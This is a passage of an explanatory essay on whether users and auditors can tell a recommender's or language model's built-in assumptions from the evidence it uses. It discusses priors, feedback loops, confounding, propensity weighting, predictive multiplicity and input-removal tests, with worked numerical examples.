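# Whether Users and Auditors Can Tell Model Assumptions from Signals in Recommenders and Language Models

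## Assumptions and signals in recommenders and language models

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (films, products, posts) to show a particular person. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People rely on both to respond to something specific, such as a viewer's taste, a document, or a question about a photograph. But sometimes the system would have produced the same output for nearly anyone, and usually nothing on the screen shows when this has happened.

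A *signal* is information, in the input or the data, about the particular user, document, image or fact being considered. A *model assumption* is a tendency that comes from a model's design, training objective or training data and shapes its output regardless of the evidence in a particular case. Assumptions can be true. For example, a film service that predicts a new subscriber will like what most subscribers liked will often be right, even though it has no information about her. A *prior* is the distribution of outputs a model would give before it receives the evidence about a particular case.

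### How a recommender fills in a table

The classic recommender starts from a table with one row per user and one column per item. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, give a small example with star ratings:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| User 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
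| User 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

The task is to predict the two ratings with question marks and recommend the item with the higher one. The oldest method takes a weighted average of other people's ratings, giving more weight to people whose past ratings resemble user 1's. Three users rated item 4, at 1, 2 and 2, so its average must be between 1 and 2. Two users rated item 5, at 5 and 3, so its average must be between 3 and 5, and the method recommends item 5 whatever the weights. User 2, who gave item 5 the 5, also agrees exactly with user 1 on both items they have in common. This is about as close to pure signal as a recommendation can be, but the method still assumes that people who agreed before will agree again.

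Real tables are mostly empty, and the "similar" users in them may not be very similar. Designers therefore assume some structure that can fill the gaps. The best-known choice is matrix factorisation, which gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length. The predicted score is their dot product: multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Training looks for the numbers that minimise

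$$\sum_{u,i}(r_{ui}-q_i^\top p_u)^2+\lambda(\lVert p\rVert+\lVert q\rVert).$$

The first part measures the error on the known ratings $r_{ui}$. The second part penalizes large numbers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Castells and Jannach point out two assumptions here: that a few hidden factors describe people's interests, and that the dot product captures how interest arises from them.

The penalty also amounts to an assumption. It pulls every user's numbers toward zero, and only that user's ratings pull them away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, interprets this kind of penalty in Bayesian terms. If the designer assumes the data are noisier, $\lambda$ is larger and the pull toward the prior is stronger. A wider prior makes $\lambda$ smaller and gives the data more influence.

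When a user has rated nothing, her numbers stay at zero. In a common variant of the model, each item also has an offset, roughly its average rating, so her list ranks items by those offsets. Every other newcomer gets the same list, possibly under a heading like "picked for you".

### How a language model combines weights and context

A language model can draw on two sources for an answer. Its *stored knowledge* is held in its weights, the numerical settings fixed by training. The field usually calls this parametric knowledge, as in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026). Its *context* is the text, images or history that arrive with the request. The model passes the context through the weights and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Because a single calculation uses both sources, the finished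 sentence doesn't show which source its content came from.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates assumptions and signals with a question about Austria's official language. A model can answer from stored knowledge, but if the user first tells it to pretend that the language is Tagalog, the context favors a different answer. The context's influence should depend on how much the model already knows about the subject. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) compares a prompt in which Harry hugs Voldemort with one in which Susie hugs Alia, each followed by a question about how friendly the pair are. One hug may not outweigh the many descriptions of Harry Potter and Voldemort as enemies in training text, whereas the model has almost no information about Susie and Alia besides the hug.

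That sounds like Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a prior, and several researchers describe it that way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says that a model learns a space of concepts during training and a prompt then evokes some of them more than others. The program need not contain Bayes' rule. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, an ideally trained model approximates the rule's answers without applying it to an explicit prior. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly limits the claim, because the supporting results concern idealised predictors and small models on controlled tasks and don't prove that an arbitrary natural-language prompt triggers Bayesian inference.

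### Where assumptions enter

No system can do without assumptions. The table above, for example, does not rule out user 1 giving item 5 a single star. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of the field, explain that a learner without assumptions cannot generalise, because the unseen cases could take any value. Designers add many assumptions on purpose, to get better or faster predictions, but these help most where there is least signal to check them against. In True Theta's *How to Understand Recommender Systems* (2024), a practitioner reports having seen matrix factorisation prove useful only when the table is severely sparse, and says its assumptions add little where reasonably similar users exist.

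Some assumptions come from the model's structure. Suppose a matrix factorisation gives each user and each item a single number, and multiplies the two to get a score. All users with a positive number get the same ranking, and all users with a negative number get that ranking in reverse, so the model can offer only two rankings however many users it has. Longer vectors allow more rankings, but *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) shows that models with too few dimensions still cannot produce most rankings. Low-dimensional models also overfit to popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour widely consumed items more than a user's own taste supports.

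The training objective brings in further assumptions, because somebody has to decide what counts as success. X (2026), in the documentation for its "For You" feed, describes a model that predicts the probability of fifteen reactions to a post, including liking, replying, sharing and blocking the author. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number, positive for welcome reactions and negative for unwelcome ones, and adds the results to get the post's score. X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. That may be true, and the probabilities may reflect a good deal of signal about the viewer, but the multipliers are still a human judgement about what each reaction is worth. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that documentation from 2023 gave a reply the same weight as 27 likes. In the later release they audited, the default settings multiply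 a post's score by 0.75 if it is a reply and by 0.75 again if the viewer doesn't follow its author, so a stranger's reply keeps 0.5625 of its original score.

Training data also carry assumptions, often ones nobody chose. Du and colleagues describe a known fault in systems that extract relations from text. A model may link Switzerland with the relation "country of residence" in a sentence unrelated to where anyone lives, because the two often appeared together in training. Rating data have a similar bias. If people mostly rate what they like, high ratings are over-represented. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) found that even a simple model of why ratings are missing improved predictions compared with assuming they were missing at random.

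Systems also make default assumptions about who the user is. A chatbot asked for a dinner recipe with no other details has to assume the user's country, kitchen equipment and diet. Some systems make such guesses explicit. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a developer's blog post on X's released code, describes a step that guesses the viewer's gender and gives a confidence score. The lower the confidence, the more such a label tends to reflect the population the guess is based on rather than the viewer.

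### The same output from two models

Bayes' rule shows how completely an output can hide its origin. In its odds form the rule is

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the user likes the film, divided by its probability if she doesn't. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is uninformative.

Model A starts at odds of 4:1 that a user likes a certain film. Its evidence is that she logged in on a Tuesday, which is equally common among people who like the film and people who don't, so the odds stay at 4:1, a probability of 0.8. Model B starts at 1:1. Its evidence is that she finished three earlier films by the same director, which is four times as common among people who like this film as among people who don't, so the odds rise to 4:1 and B also outputs 0.8. Model C starts at 2:1, and its evidence is twice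 as common among people who like the film, so it outputs 0.8 too.

| | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Output | Output without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4:1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 1:1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 2:1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The output of 0.8 determines only the product of two unknown numbers, and infinitely many pairs have a product of 4, so examining the output alone cannot separate them. Withholding the evidence can, at least in this simple case.

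Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave actual language models an explicit prior over invented protein classes, the exact probabilities of each experimental result, and then the results themselves. Without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, all five models gave probabilities far from the correct ones. Three of the models had such a mode, and with it they came close to the exact answers on problems with a neat solution.

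They also found that when they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule they checked. Contradictions were much rarer within a single conversation. A probability that a model states in one conversation may therefore not be the prior it uses in another.

### Three questions that people run together

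There are three separate questions: whether the output depended on this input, whether the data reflect the world, and whether the assumption is true.

Suppose that 80 percent of all users like the film. Model A's assumption is then true, and 0.8 is the right estimate for a user about whom it has no useful information. Model B's assumption of even odds is false. With the correct prior odds of 4:1, B's evidence would have raised the odds to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94, so B has the worse estimate even though its output followed the signal. If only half of all users like the film, B is right and A's estimate is too high. Removing the evidence gives the same result in both cases: A's output doesn't change and B's does. The test therefore shows whether a model's output depends on the evidence, but not whether its prior is true.

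Data quality is a separate problem. B's ratio of 4 is based on past viewing records. If the service automatically plays a director's films one after another, finishing three of them is much weaker evidence than the ratio implies. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem with missing clicks, which can mean that a user disliked an item or never saw it. The problem grows when a system learns from records that its own recommendations produced, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

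The source of an answer and its correctness are also separate questions in language models. A model that answers "German" after being told to pretend that Austrians speak Tagalog has ignored its context but answered correctly. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) make this distinction in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, and they found that models can still answer wrongly when they draw on the intended source. Their opening case is an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline had no such rule, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. Knowing that the answer hadn't come from the airline's policy would have been a reason to verify it, but an answer taken from an outdated policy page would have passed a check of its source and still been wrong.

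### What a person would need in order to tell

A person needs a comparison case even to tell whether an output depends on a particular input. The comparison should use the same request with that input missing or different and everything else unchanged. For X's feed, Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts with the author's paid verification badge switched on and off.

She also needs access to run the comparison. A subscriber sees one feed, built from her own history, and can't see the feed she would have had without it. The code that X released, which Bekavac and Mayer examined, runs to roughly 615,000 lines but omits the ranking models and the live values of the 30 ranking weights, all of which default to zero in the public version. An auditor can therefore confirm that the badge enters the ranking, but not whether it raises a post's score. Augenstein notes that methods for tracing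 a language model's prediction to particular training examples or parts of the network take a lot of computation and require the full set of weights.

Finally, she needs a way to interpret the result. Suppose the film service recommends anything that scores above 0.6. Model C's film appears on the list with the evidence (0.80) and without it (0.67), so a viewer who compares the two lists would conclude that her history made no difference, even though it accounted for half of the shift from even odds to 4:1 on a logarithmic scale. Du and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the full probability distribution over possible answers with and without the context, since the probabilities can shift without changing the top answer. But that comparison requires the probabilities, which a list of titles or a paragraph of chat doesn't show.

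## What a recommender's data leave undetermined

Even with a film service's complete records of users, films, viewings and ratings, an auditor couldn't infer anyone's taste directly from the records. People watch what they come across, and an earlier version of the service's recommender decided much of what they came across.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this *algorithmic confounding* in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. A confounder influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so the two go together whether or not one produces the other. Here the confounder is the user's taste, which shaped her past viewing, and through it her recommendations, and also shapes what she watches tonight. If the platform fits a model to tonight's viewing and ignores the recommendations, it can't separate what she would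 have picked anyway from what she watched because it was recommended.

Recommendations can drive a large share of recorded behaviour. In *Yambda-5B*, Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) released 4.79 billion events from the Yandex.Music streaming service, each marked as organic or recommendation-driven. Recommendations accounted for 48.74% of listens and 42.30% of likes. The mark records only how a listener reached a track. The listener might have found a recommended song anyway, and a search marked as organic may follow a recommendation from the week before.

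Which ratings are missing also depends on taste, a pattern *PUID* (2026) calls *missing not at random*. Suppose 60 of 100 viewers rate a film and give it an average of 4 stars. The true average across all 100 could be anywhere from 2.8, if the other 40 would all have given it 1 star, to 4.4, if they would all have given it 5. The 60 ratings alone cannot narrow that range. *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) claims that no method can identify the underlying preference from such data. That claim is too strong if it rules out adding an assumption about why people don't rate, or collecting some ratings in a different way. Either can make an estimate possible, but its accuracy then depends on the assumption or the new data.

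In *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, Xu, Xu and Yang (2023) compared ratings with what users liked, using Reasoner, a dataset that holds both ratings and a label for whether the user truly liked the item. They counted ratings of 4 and above as positive and all others as negative. Users had liked a large proportion of the "negative" items and disliked some of the "positive" ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the earlier recommender, but their evidence for this is weak. Someone who gives a film three stars may still say she liked it, so the cut-off at 4 could produce much of the mismatch with no recommender involved. The comparison does show that a common way of turning ratings into likes and dislikes mislabels many of them.

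Logging everything that went into each recommendation doesn't prevent confounding if the model is then trained without some of that information. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, by Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo (2025), shows how ordinary engineering can cause this. For example, a shop's model might use data on which customers have children and show toys mainly to them, so toys get plenty of clicks. If the engineers then decide that the data on children isn't worth the trouble, drop it, and retrain on the same log, the new model will learn that people click on toys and start showing them to everybody.

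In Merkov and colleagues' simulation of this sequence, the click rate fell on the first day after the feature was removed and recovered the next day, because by then the log came from a system that didn't use the feature. Waiting doesn't help in an A/B test where one group of users gets the model with the feature, another gets the model without it, and both models are trained on the combined log. The model without the feature then stays confounded for as long as the test runs, and looks worse than it is. Training each model on its own group's log removes the problem but leaves less data for each.

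### Retraining on the results

One round of confounding may do little harm. To study its effects over many rounds, Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each user got a fixed true benefit, or *utility*, from each item and knew most of that benefit in advance. At each step, she chose one item by weighing her own estimate of its utility against its position in the recommended list. Because the researchers had set the true preferences, they could compare behaviour under each recommender with behaviour under an ideal one that ranked items by true utility.

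The study measured homogeneity by pairing each user with the user whom the recommender considered most similar, and computing the overlap in what the two had consumed (items in common divided by all items that either had consumed). Some overlap is appropriate because similar people like similar things, so the study compared it with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained at every step on all the data so far, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal level, and it kept growing without a matching gain in utility. The users who did worst tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most on that of the user they were paired with.

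*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes how a system that pools its past data as if each round were independent can wrongly infer that two users have the same preferences, recommend the same things to both, and receive data that seem to confirm the inference.

These results come from simulated users with fixed tastes, so they don't show how large the effect is on a real platform. Chaney and colleagues got the same findings with other ways of weighting list position. When they paired users at random instead of by similarity, homogeneity still rose under every recommender except the random one, and it rose most under recommendation by popularity.

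The loop also biases evaluation. Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some recorded choices and checking whether it predicts them. If an earlier recommender influenced those choices, the test favours new recommenders that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a research site that recommends films based on the behaviour of similar users, a method called collaborative filtering. Collaborative filtering will probably do well on the site's public datasets, which are among the most used in the field, partly because it influenced the choices they record.

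### Subtracting the recommender

If observed ratings are a mixture, perhaps someone can take the mixture apart. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to do so from a single snapshot of the ratings table, with no record of what the system recommended. They start from

$$R_{\text{obs}}=R_{\text{true}}+R_{\text{recom}},$$

where the first table on the right holds the ratings that come from users' own preferences and the second holds the recommender's contribution. As they acknowledge, this can't be solved as it stands, since any given rating could belong to either table. They add five assumptions.

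1. The recommender works from similarities between items, so that $R_{\text{obs}}=R_{\text{true}}+H\odot(R_{\text{obs}}S)$. Here $S$ holds the similarities, and $H$ marks the places where a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.
2. Nobody can know $H$ without interviewing the users, so a probability of acceptance replaces it.
3. Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's column of ratings, are about the same in the true and observed tables. This allows the researchers to centre and rescale both tables, written with hats below, and to express the similarities as $\hat R_{\text{true}}^\top\hat R_{\text{true}}$.
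4. A single number $\alpha$, above 0 and at most 1, governs the strength of feedback, and each further round counts for one more power of $\alpha$.
5. The feedback is weak enough for the sum of all the rounds to converge.

Feeding the recommender's output back into itself then gives a series,

$$\hat R_{\text{obs}}=\hat R_{\text{true}}\left(I+\alpha\hat R_{\text{true}}^\top\hat R_{\text{true}}+\alpha^2(\hat R_{\text{true}}^\top\hat R_{\text{true}})^2+\dots\right)=\hat R_{\text{true}}\left(I-\alpha\hat R_{\text{true}}^\top\hat R_{\text{true}}\right)^{-1}.$$

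The next step uses the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern pairs a profile of users with a profile of items, and a *singular value* $\sigma$ gives its strength. Under the series above, feedback leaves the patterns alone and changes only their strengths:

$$\sigma_{\text{obs}}=\sigma_{\text{true}}\left(1+\alpha\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{true}}^4+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1-\alpha\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}.$$

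Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation, $\alpha\sigma_{\text{obs}}\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{true}}-\sigma_{\text{obs}}=0$, whose positive root is Sinha and colleagues' formula:

$$\sigma_{\text{true}}=\frac{-1}{2\alpha\sigma_{\text{obs}}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}+\frac{1}{\alpha}}.$$

Take an observed value of 1. If $\alpha=1$, the true value is $-0.5+\sqrt{1.25}=0.618$. If $\alpha=0.5$, it is $-1+\sqrt{3}=0.732$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, meaning no feedback, it approaches 1. Weaker and stronger patterns behave differently:

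| Observed strength | True strength if $\alpha=1$ | True strength if $\alpha=0.5$ | True strength without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.732 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.847 | 1.120 | 3 |

So the correction also rests on an assumption, and $\alpha$ can't be determined from the table alone. The last row is more worrying, because the method barely changes faint patterns but cuts the strongest by more than half. That amounts to assuming that a pattern many users share comes mostly from the recommender. Sometimes it does, but people also agree about films because some films are good, and the formula treats both kinds of agreement alike.

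Sinha and colleagues measure influence by plotting each item's recovered ratings against its observed ratings. Without a recommender, the points should fall close to a line, so each rating's score measures how far it departs from that line. A dataset's overall score is the fraction of its ratings that score above zero. They set $\alpha=1$ in every run on real data because that setting separates the two kinds of rating most sharply.

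| Dataset | Influence score |
|---|---|
| Jester (jokes), two versions | 0.039 and 0.049 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | 0.107 |
| Fine Foods | 0.121 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | 0.151 |
| RateBeer | 0.153 |
| Wine Ratings | 0.160 |
| BeerAdvocate | 0.222 |
| Netflix | 0.266 |
| MovieLens, three versions of increasing size | 0.283, 0.303 and 0.382 |

Jester, which Sinha and colleagues describe as having had no recommender, scores lower than Netflix and MovieLens, which had one. The best comparison in the table is MusicLab, an experiment in which only some people could see how often others had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts raised the score from 0.107 to 0.151. But neither version recommended one item on the basis of another, so a score of about 0.1 can appear without a recommender. The Netflix figure therefore doesn't show that 27% of ratings came from the recommender.

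The three beer and wine datasets scored higher than Fine Foods, which surprised the researchers. They conjecture that features such as a wine's age or a beer's strength affect how everyone rates it. If so, the score has picked up shared taste, as we would expect from the table of singular values. The researchers also take Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommendations matched users' real tastes better than MovieLens's did. They may be right, but the two runs used different minimum numbers of ratings per item, and the sites had different users and films.

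The method did well on artificial data, where they knew which ratings the recommender had caused. They generated true ratings for 1,000 users and 100 items, let a recommender fill in more over ten rounds, and used the method to identify the ratings it had caused. Success depended on $\alpha$ and on how full the original table was, and the overall score rose linearly with the true effect. But the artificial recommender worked from similarities between items, as the first assumption requires, so another kind of recommender would be a harder test.

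Netflix's catalogue provides some looser support. Sinha and colleagues expected television series to depend less on recommendations, since a series takes commitment and has its own following. Series did cluster among the titles with low scores. Of 40 series with several seasons, 31 had a higher score for the first season than for the second, which fits the idea that people need a recommendation more to start a series than to continue it.

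### When a modelling choice produces the finding

Instead of the ratings, an auditor might examine what the model has learned, such as which films it treats as similar. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent two items. It is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that these values are arbitrary for some matrix factorisation models.

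Such a model's scores are dot products, so doubling every item's first number and halving every user's first number leaves each score the same. Here are three versions of one small model:

| | User | Film A | Film B | Score for A | Score for B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Version 2 | (1.5, 2) | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
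| Version 3 | (6, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | 4 | 2 | −0.88 |

All three versions make identical recommendations, and no number of ratings could distinguish them. But an auditor who looks at cosines will report that the system treats A and B as unrelated, nearly the same, or nearly opposite, depending on which version training happened to produce.

This ambiguity depends on the penalty in the training objective. If the penalty applies to the predicted scores, rescaling doesn't change the penalty, so the ambiguity remains. If it applies to the users' and items' numbers separately, as in the formula in the previous section, Steck and colleagues show that the standard squared form of the penalty fixes the scale and therefore the cosines. They leave open whether those cosines are the right ones. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five known groups, three reasonable rescalings of the same trained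 model gave very different results for which items belonged together, and the model with the separate penalty gave a further different result.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but disputes the lesson drawn from it. He argues that if training forces every item's list to have length 1, the freedom to rescale disappears and the cosines become meaningful. Forcing the lists to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already altered the angles. This is good practical advice, although his proof overlooks a special case. If films A and B in version 1 are shrunk to length 1, and their first numbers are then multiplied by 1.22 and their second by 0.71, both still have length 1, but their cosine changes from 0 to 0.5. Items in a real catalogue point in many different directions, so no such rescaling would keep every length at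 1, and his conclusion should hold in practice. Even then, the designer's choice of a geometry in which length carries no information is a further assumption.

Simulations have a similar weakness. To study feedback loops without a live platform, researchers need a rule for how a person picks from a list of recommendations, known as a *choice model*. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) compared fourteen such rules with the recorded behaviour of 2,461 MovieLens users over two years, under five recommenders. Some rules had users take the top two items, some had them pick at random, and others made them less likely to pick items lower on the list.

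A steep version of the last kind of rule best reproduced the mix of genres people watched, yet it was the best fit for at most 25.8% of users under any recommender. Another rule was best at matching the actual films people chose under three of the five recommenders, but it also most often gave the worst match on genres. So which choice model is "most realistic" depends on which aspect of behaviour the researcher measures. Even the best combination matched at least one of a user's real film choices in only about 4% of the simulated months. Giving each user the rule that suited her improved the match on genres only slightly.

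A choice model can determine much of a simulation's outcome in advance. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach have simulated users pick any of 30 recommended items with equal probability and rate it at about 4 stars, whichever item it is. This cleanly isolates how algorithms respond to their own output, which was the purpose of the study. But the new ratings give no information about users' tastes beyond what the recommended list already reflected, so a rise in popularity bias in such a simulation can't show that real users would accept it.

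How researchers compare results can also reverse a conclusion. Several studies have found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied while making people more alike. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated the loop on Amazon purchase records and Last.fm listening records, varying how often users took a recommendation rather than choosing for themselves. At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations appeared to consume more varied items. But when the researchers followed users over time with reliance held fixed, the variety of their consumption fell under every recommender.

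Both observations can be true. In a made-up example, variety starts at 10 for everyone and falls to 6 among light users of recommendations and 7 among heavy users. Comparing only the final values would suggest that recommendations help, even though variety fell for everyone. The result may also partly reflect what Barlacchi and colleagues assumed about unaided choice. When their users chose for themselves, they drew from a set in which 40% of items were generally popular, 40% were the user's own old favourites and only 20% were new to them. Compared with choices this familiar, almost any recommender's suggestions have a good chance of appearing more varied.

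### Showing some things at random

Platforms need better data to separate users' taste from their exposure to items, because cleverer analysis of the old data can't do it. If a platform shows an item to people chosen at random, their taste doesn't affect whether they see it, so their reactions are evidence about taste alone. Most platforms won't do this for everyone, but they can randomise a little, record the probability of each showing, and correct for it afterwards.

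That probability is called a *propensity*. The correction, *inverse-propensity weighting*, divides each recorded reaction by the propensity, so that reactions from people who were unlikely to see the item count for more. For the average liking of one film among $N$ people it is

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u\ \text{shown}}\frac{r_u}{b_u},$$

where $r_u$ is 1 if user $u$ liked the film and 0 if not, and $b_u$ is the probability that the system showed it to her.

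Say a service has 100 fans of crime drama and 100 other users. It shows a new crime film to each fan with probability 0.9 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. If everyone saw the film, 80% of fans and 20% of the others would like it, or half of all users. The log will contain about 90 fans, of whom 72 liked it, and 10 others, of whom 2 did, so the raw share of likes is 74%. Dividing each like by the probability that the user was shown the film gives the correct share, $(72/0.9+2/0.1)/200=0.5$.

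The example also shows that the estimate can depend heavily on a few people. Two people's likes now stand for a tenth of all users, and if one more of the ten had liked the film, the estimate would have been 55% instead of 50%. This is a general problem with the method. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that the estimate is right on average, but small propensities produce large weights that can dominate it. If the service had never shown the film to the second group, no weight could make up for the missing reactions.

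The propensities also have to be right. A platform that randomised on purpose knows them, but researchers with only a public dataset have to estimate them. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), they commonly use a simple formula based on how often each item appears in the data. The correction for popularity then depends on a guess about popularity. In the example, someone who believed the second group's propensity was 0.2 would arrive at 45%. *PUID* discusses methods that allow for this uncertainty by assuming only that the true propensity lies within some range of the estimate. If it could be anything from 0.05 to 0.2, the answer could be anything from 45% to 60%. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but someone still has to choose the range of propensities.

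Netflix has published the most convincing recent test. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that explores on purpose, logs its selection probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much viewing the service would lose if the next-best alternative replaced an item. This separates the item's own contribution from the effect of the prominence the model gave it. They checked these estimates against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows of titles from its home page. The estimates explained about 82% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2$ = 0.82).

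That is a strong result about a row's value to the service, but it doesn't show whether a particular viewer's list reflects her taste. The method needs logs that only Netflix has, which is one reason outside auditors build artificial accounts instead. The team also limited very small and very large propensities, accepting some bias to get steadier estimates, and left out rows with fewer than 100 observations.

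A few randomised datasets are public. For *KuaiRand* (2022), the Chinese video app Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into people's normal feeds for two weeks without telling them, and recorded twelve kinds of reaction. Older collections are much smaller. The survey *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes one in which 5,400 people each rated ten random songs and another in which each participant rated 16 random coats. These ratings are free of the recommender's influence, but ten songs are too few to show much about anyone's taste in music, so results based on them vary a great deal by chance.

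Companies worry that random recommendations annoy users, but the evidence is unclear. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports a test on the shopping platform Taobao that added randomly chosen unfamiliar items to the feed. Discovery rose by 0.12% and total views fell by 0.17%. The paper presents this as a failure on both measures, but neither change was statistically significant, so the results are also consistent with randomness doing no harm. Taobao prefers to add items that the model scores highly but hasn't yet shown. This may well be better for business, but it is worse for finding the model's errors because it never shows items that the model wrongly scores low.

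### Refitting equally good models

An easier check, which requires no experiment on users, is to retrain the model with a different random start or slightly different data. The versions that are about equally accurate can then be compared to see whether they recommend the same things to a particular person. If they don't, her recommendation was determined by something incidental rather than by the data.

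*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced the term *predictive multiplicity* for prediction problems in which competing models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) formalizes this with a tolerance $\epsilon$. A problem has predictive multiplicity if some model has an error within $\epsilon$ of the best model's and disagrees with it on at least one case. Researchers call the set of all nearly equal models the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.

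Models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different ranked lists. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) trained a model to match drug molecules with the proteins they act on, a task that, like recommendation, means ranking a large catalogue and reading only the top. Three runs with different random seeds had average precision between 0.908 and 0.922. On a separate catalogue of 468 molecules, two runs' top-ten lists for the same protein shared 2.2 molecules on average. Chance would give about 0.2, so the lists aren't noise, but a chemist who tested the top ten would test mostly different molecules depending on an arbitrary seed.

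Recommenders for ordinary users show something similar. Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, found that removing a single interaction from the training data can drastically change the recommendations for every user. Holzleitner and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 12 algorithms on film and music data, in which algorithms of similar accuracy differed widely in how much they favoured popular items. Such large differences don't always appear, however. Schmidt and Hahn (2020), in *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty*, varied two settings of a recommender and examined which items users could be brought to see at all. Most versions gave very similar answers, and only some differed significantly.

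One can also make the list itself more stable. On ratings from the Netflix Prize, a public competition, *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) compared an ordinary top-ten list with a version that may add films when the ranking around the cut-off is too close to call. The average instability score fell from 0.083 to 0.006, and the longer lists averaged only 10.75 films. That seems a reasonable trade-off, and a list with more than ten films at least indicates that the tenth place was a near tie. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead adjusts competing models until they conflict less. This keeps a loan applicant's result from depending on which of two equally accurate models the bank happened to use, but it also removes the disagreement that would have shown that the data did not settle her case.

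Refitting takes computing time and requires the training data, so most outsiders are again excluded. The result also depends on what the analyst varies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that changing a network's starting weights often made accuracy vary so much that few models stayed within the tolerance, while changing the order of the training data left many more within it.

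*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) studies models that decide who receives a limited resource. In one setting, roughly a thousand good models trained on resampled data produced 994 different allocations. A thousand trained on the same data in different orders produced 55, and about as many made by slightly changing the model's weights produced 32. An analyst who had tried only the last method might have concluded that the data nearly determined the allocation.

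For the film service, this makes disagreement between models more informative than agreement. If equally accurate models recommend different films to the same viewer, her records don't determine the choice. If they all recommend the same film, the reason may be her history, or it may be that they all learned from a log in which the old system showed that film to nearly everyone.

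## Removing or swapping the input to see whether the output changes

Refitting a model shows how far the training data determine a recommendation. Users more often want to know whether a particular input, such as a viewer's history or a patient's X-ray, affected the output. The direct way to find out is to run the system with the real input, with no input, and with somebody else's input, and compare the outputs. This is an *input removal test*, which papers call ablation.

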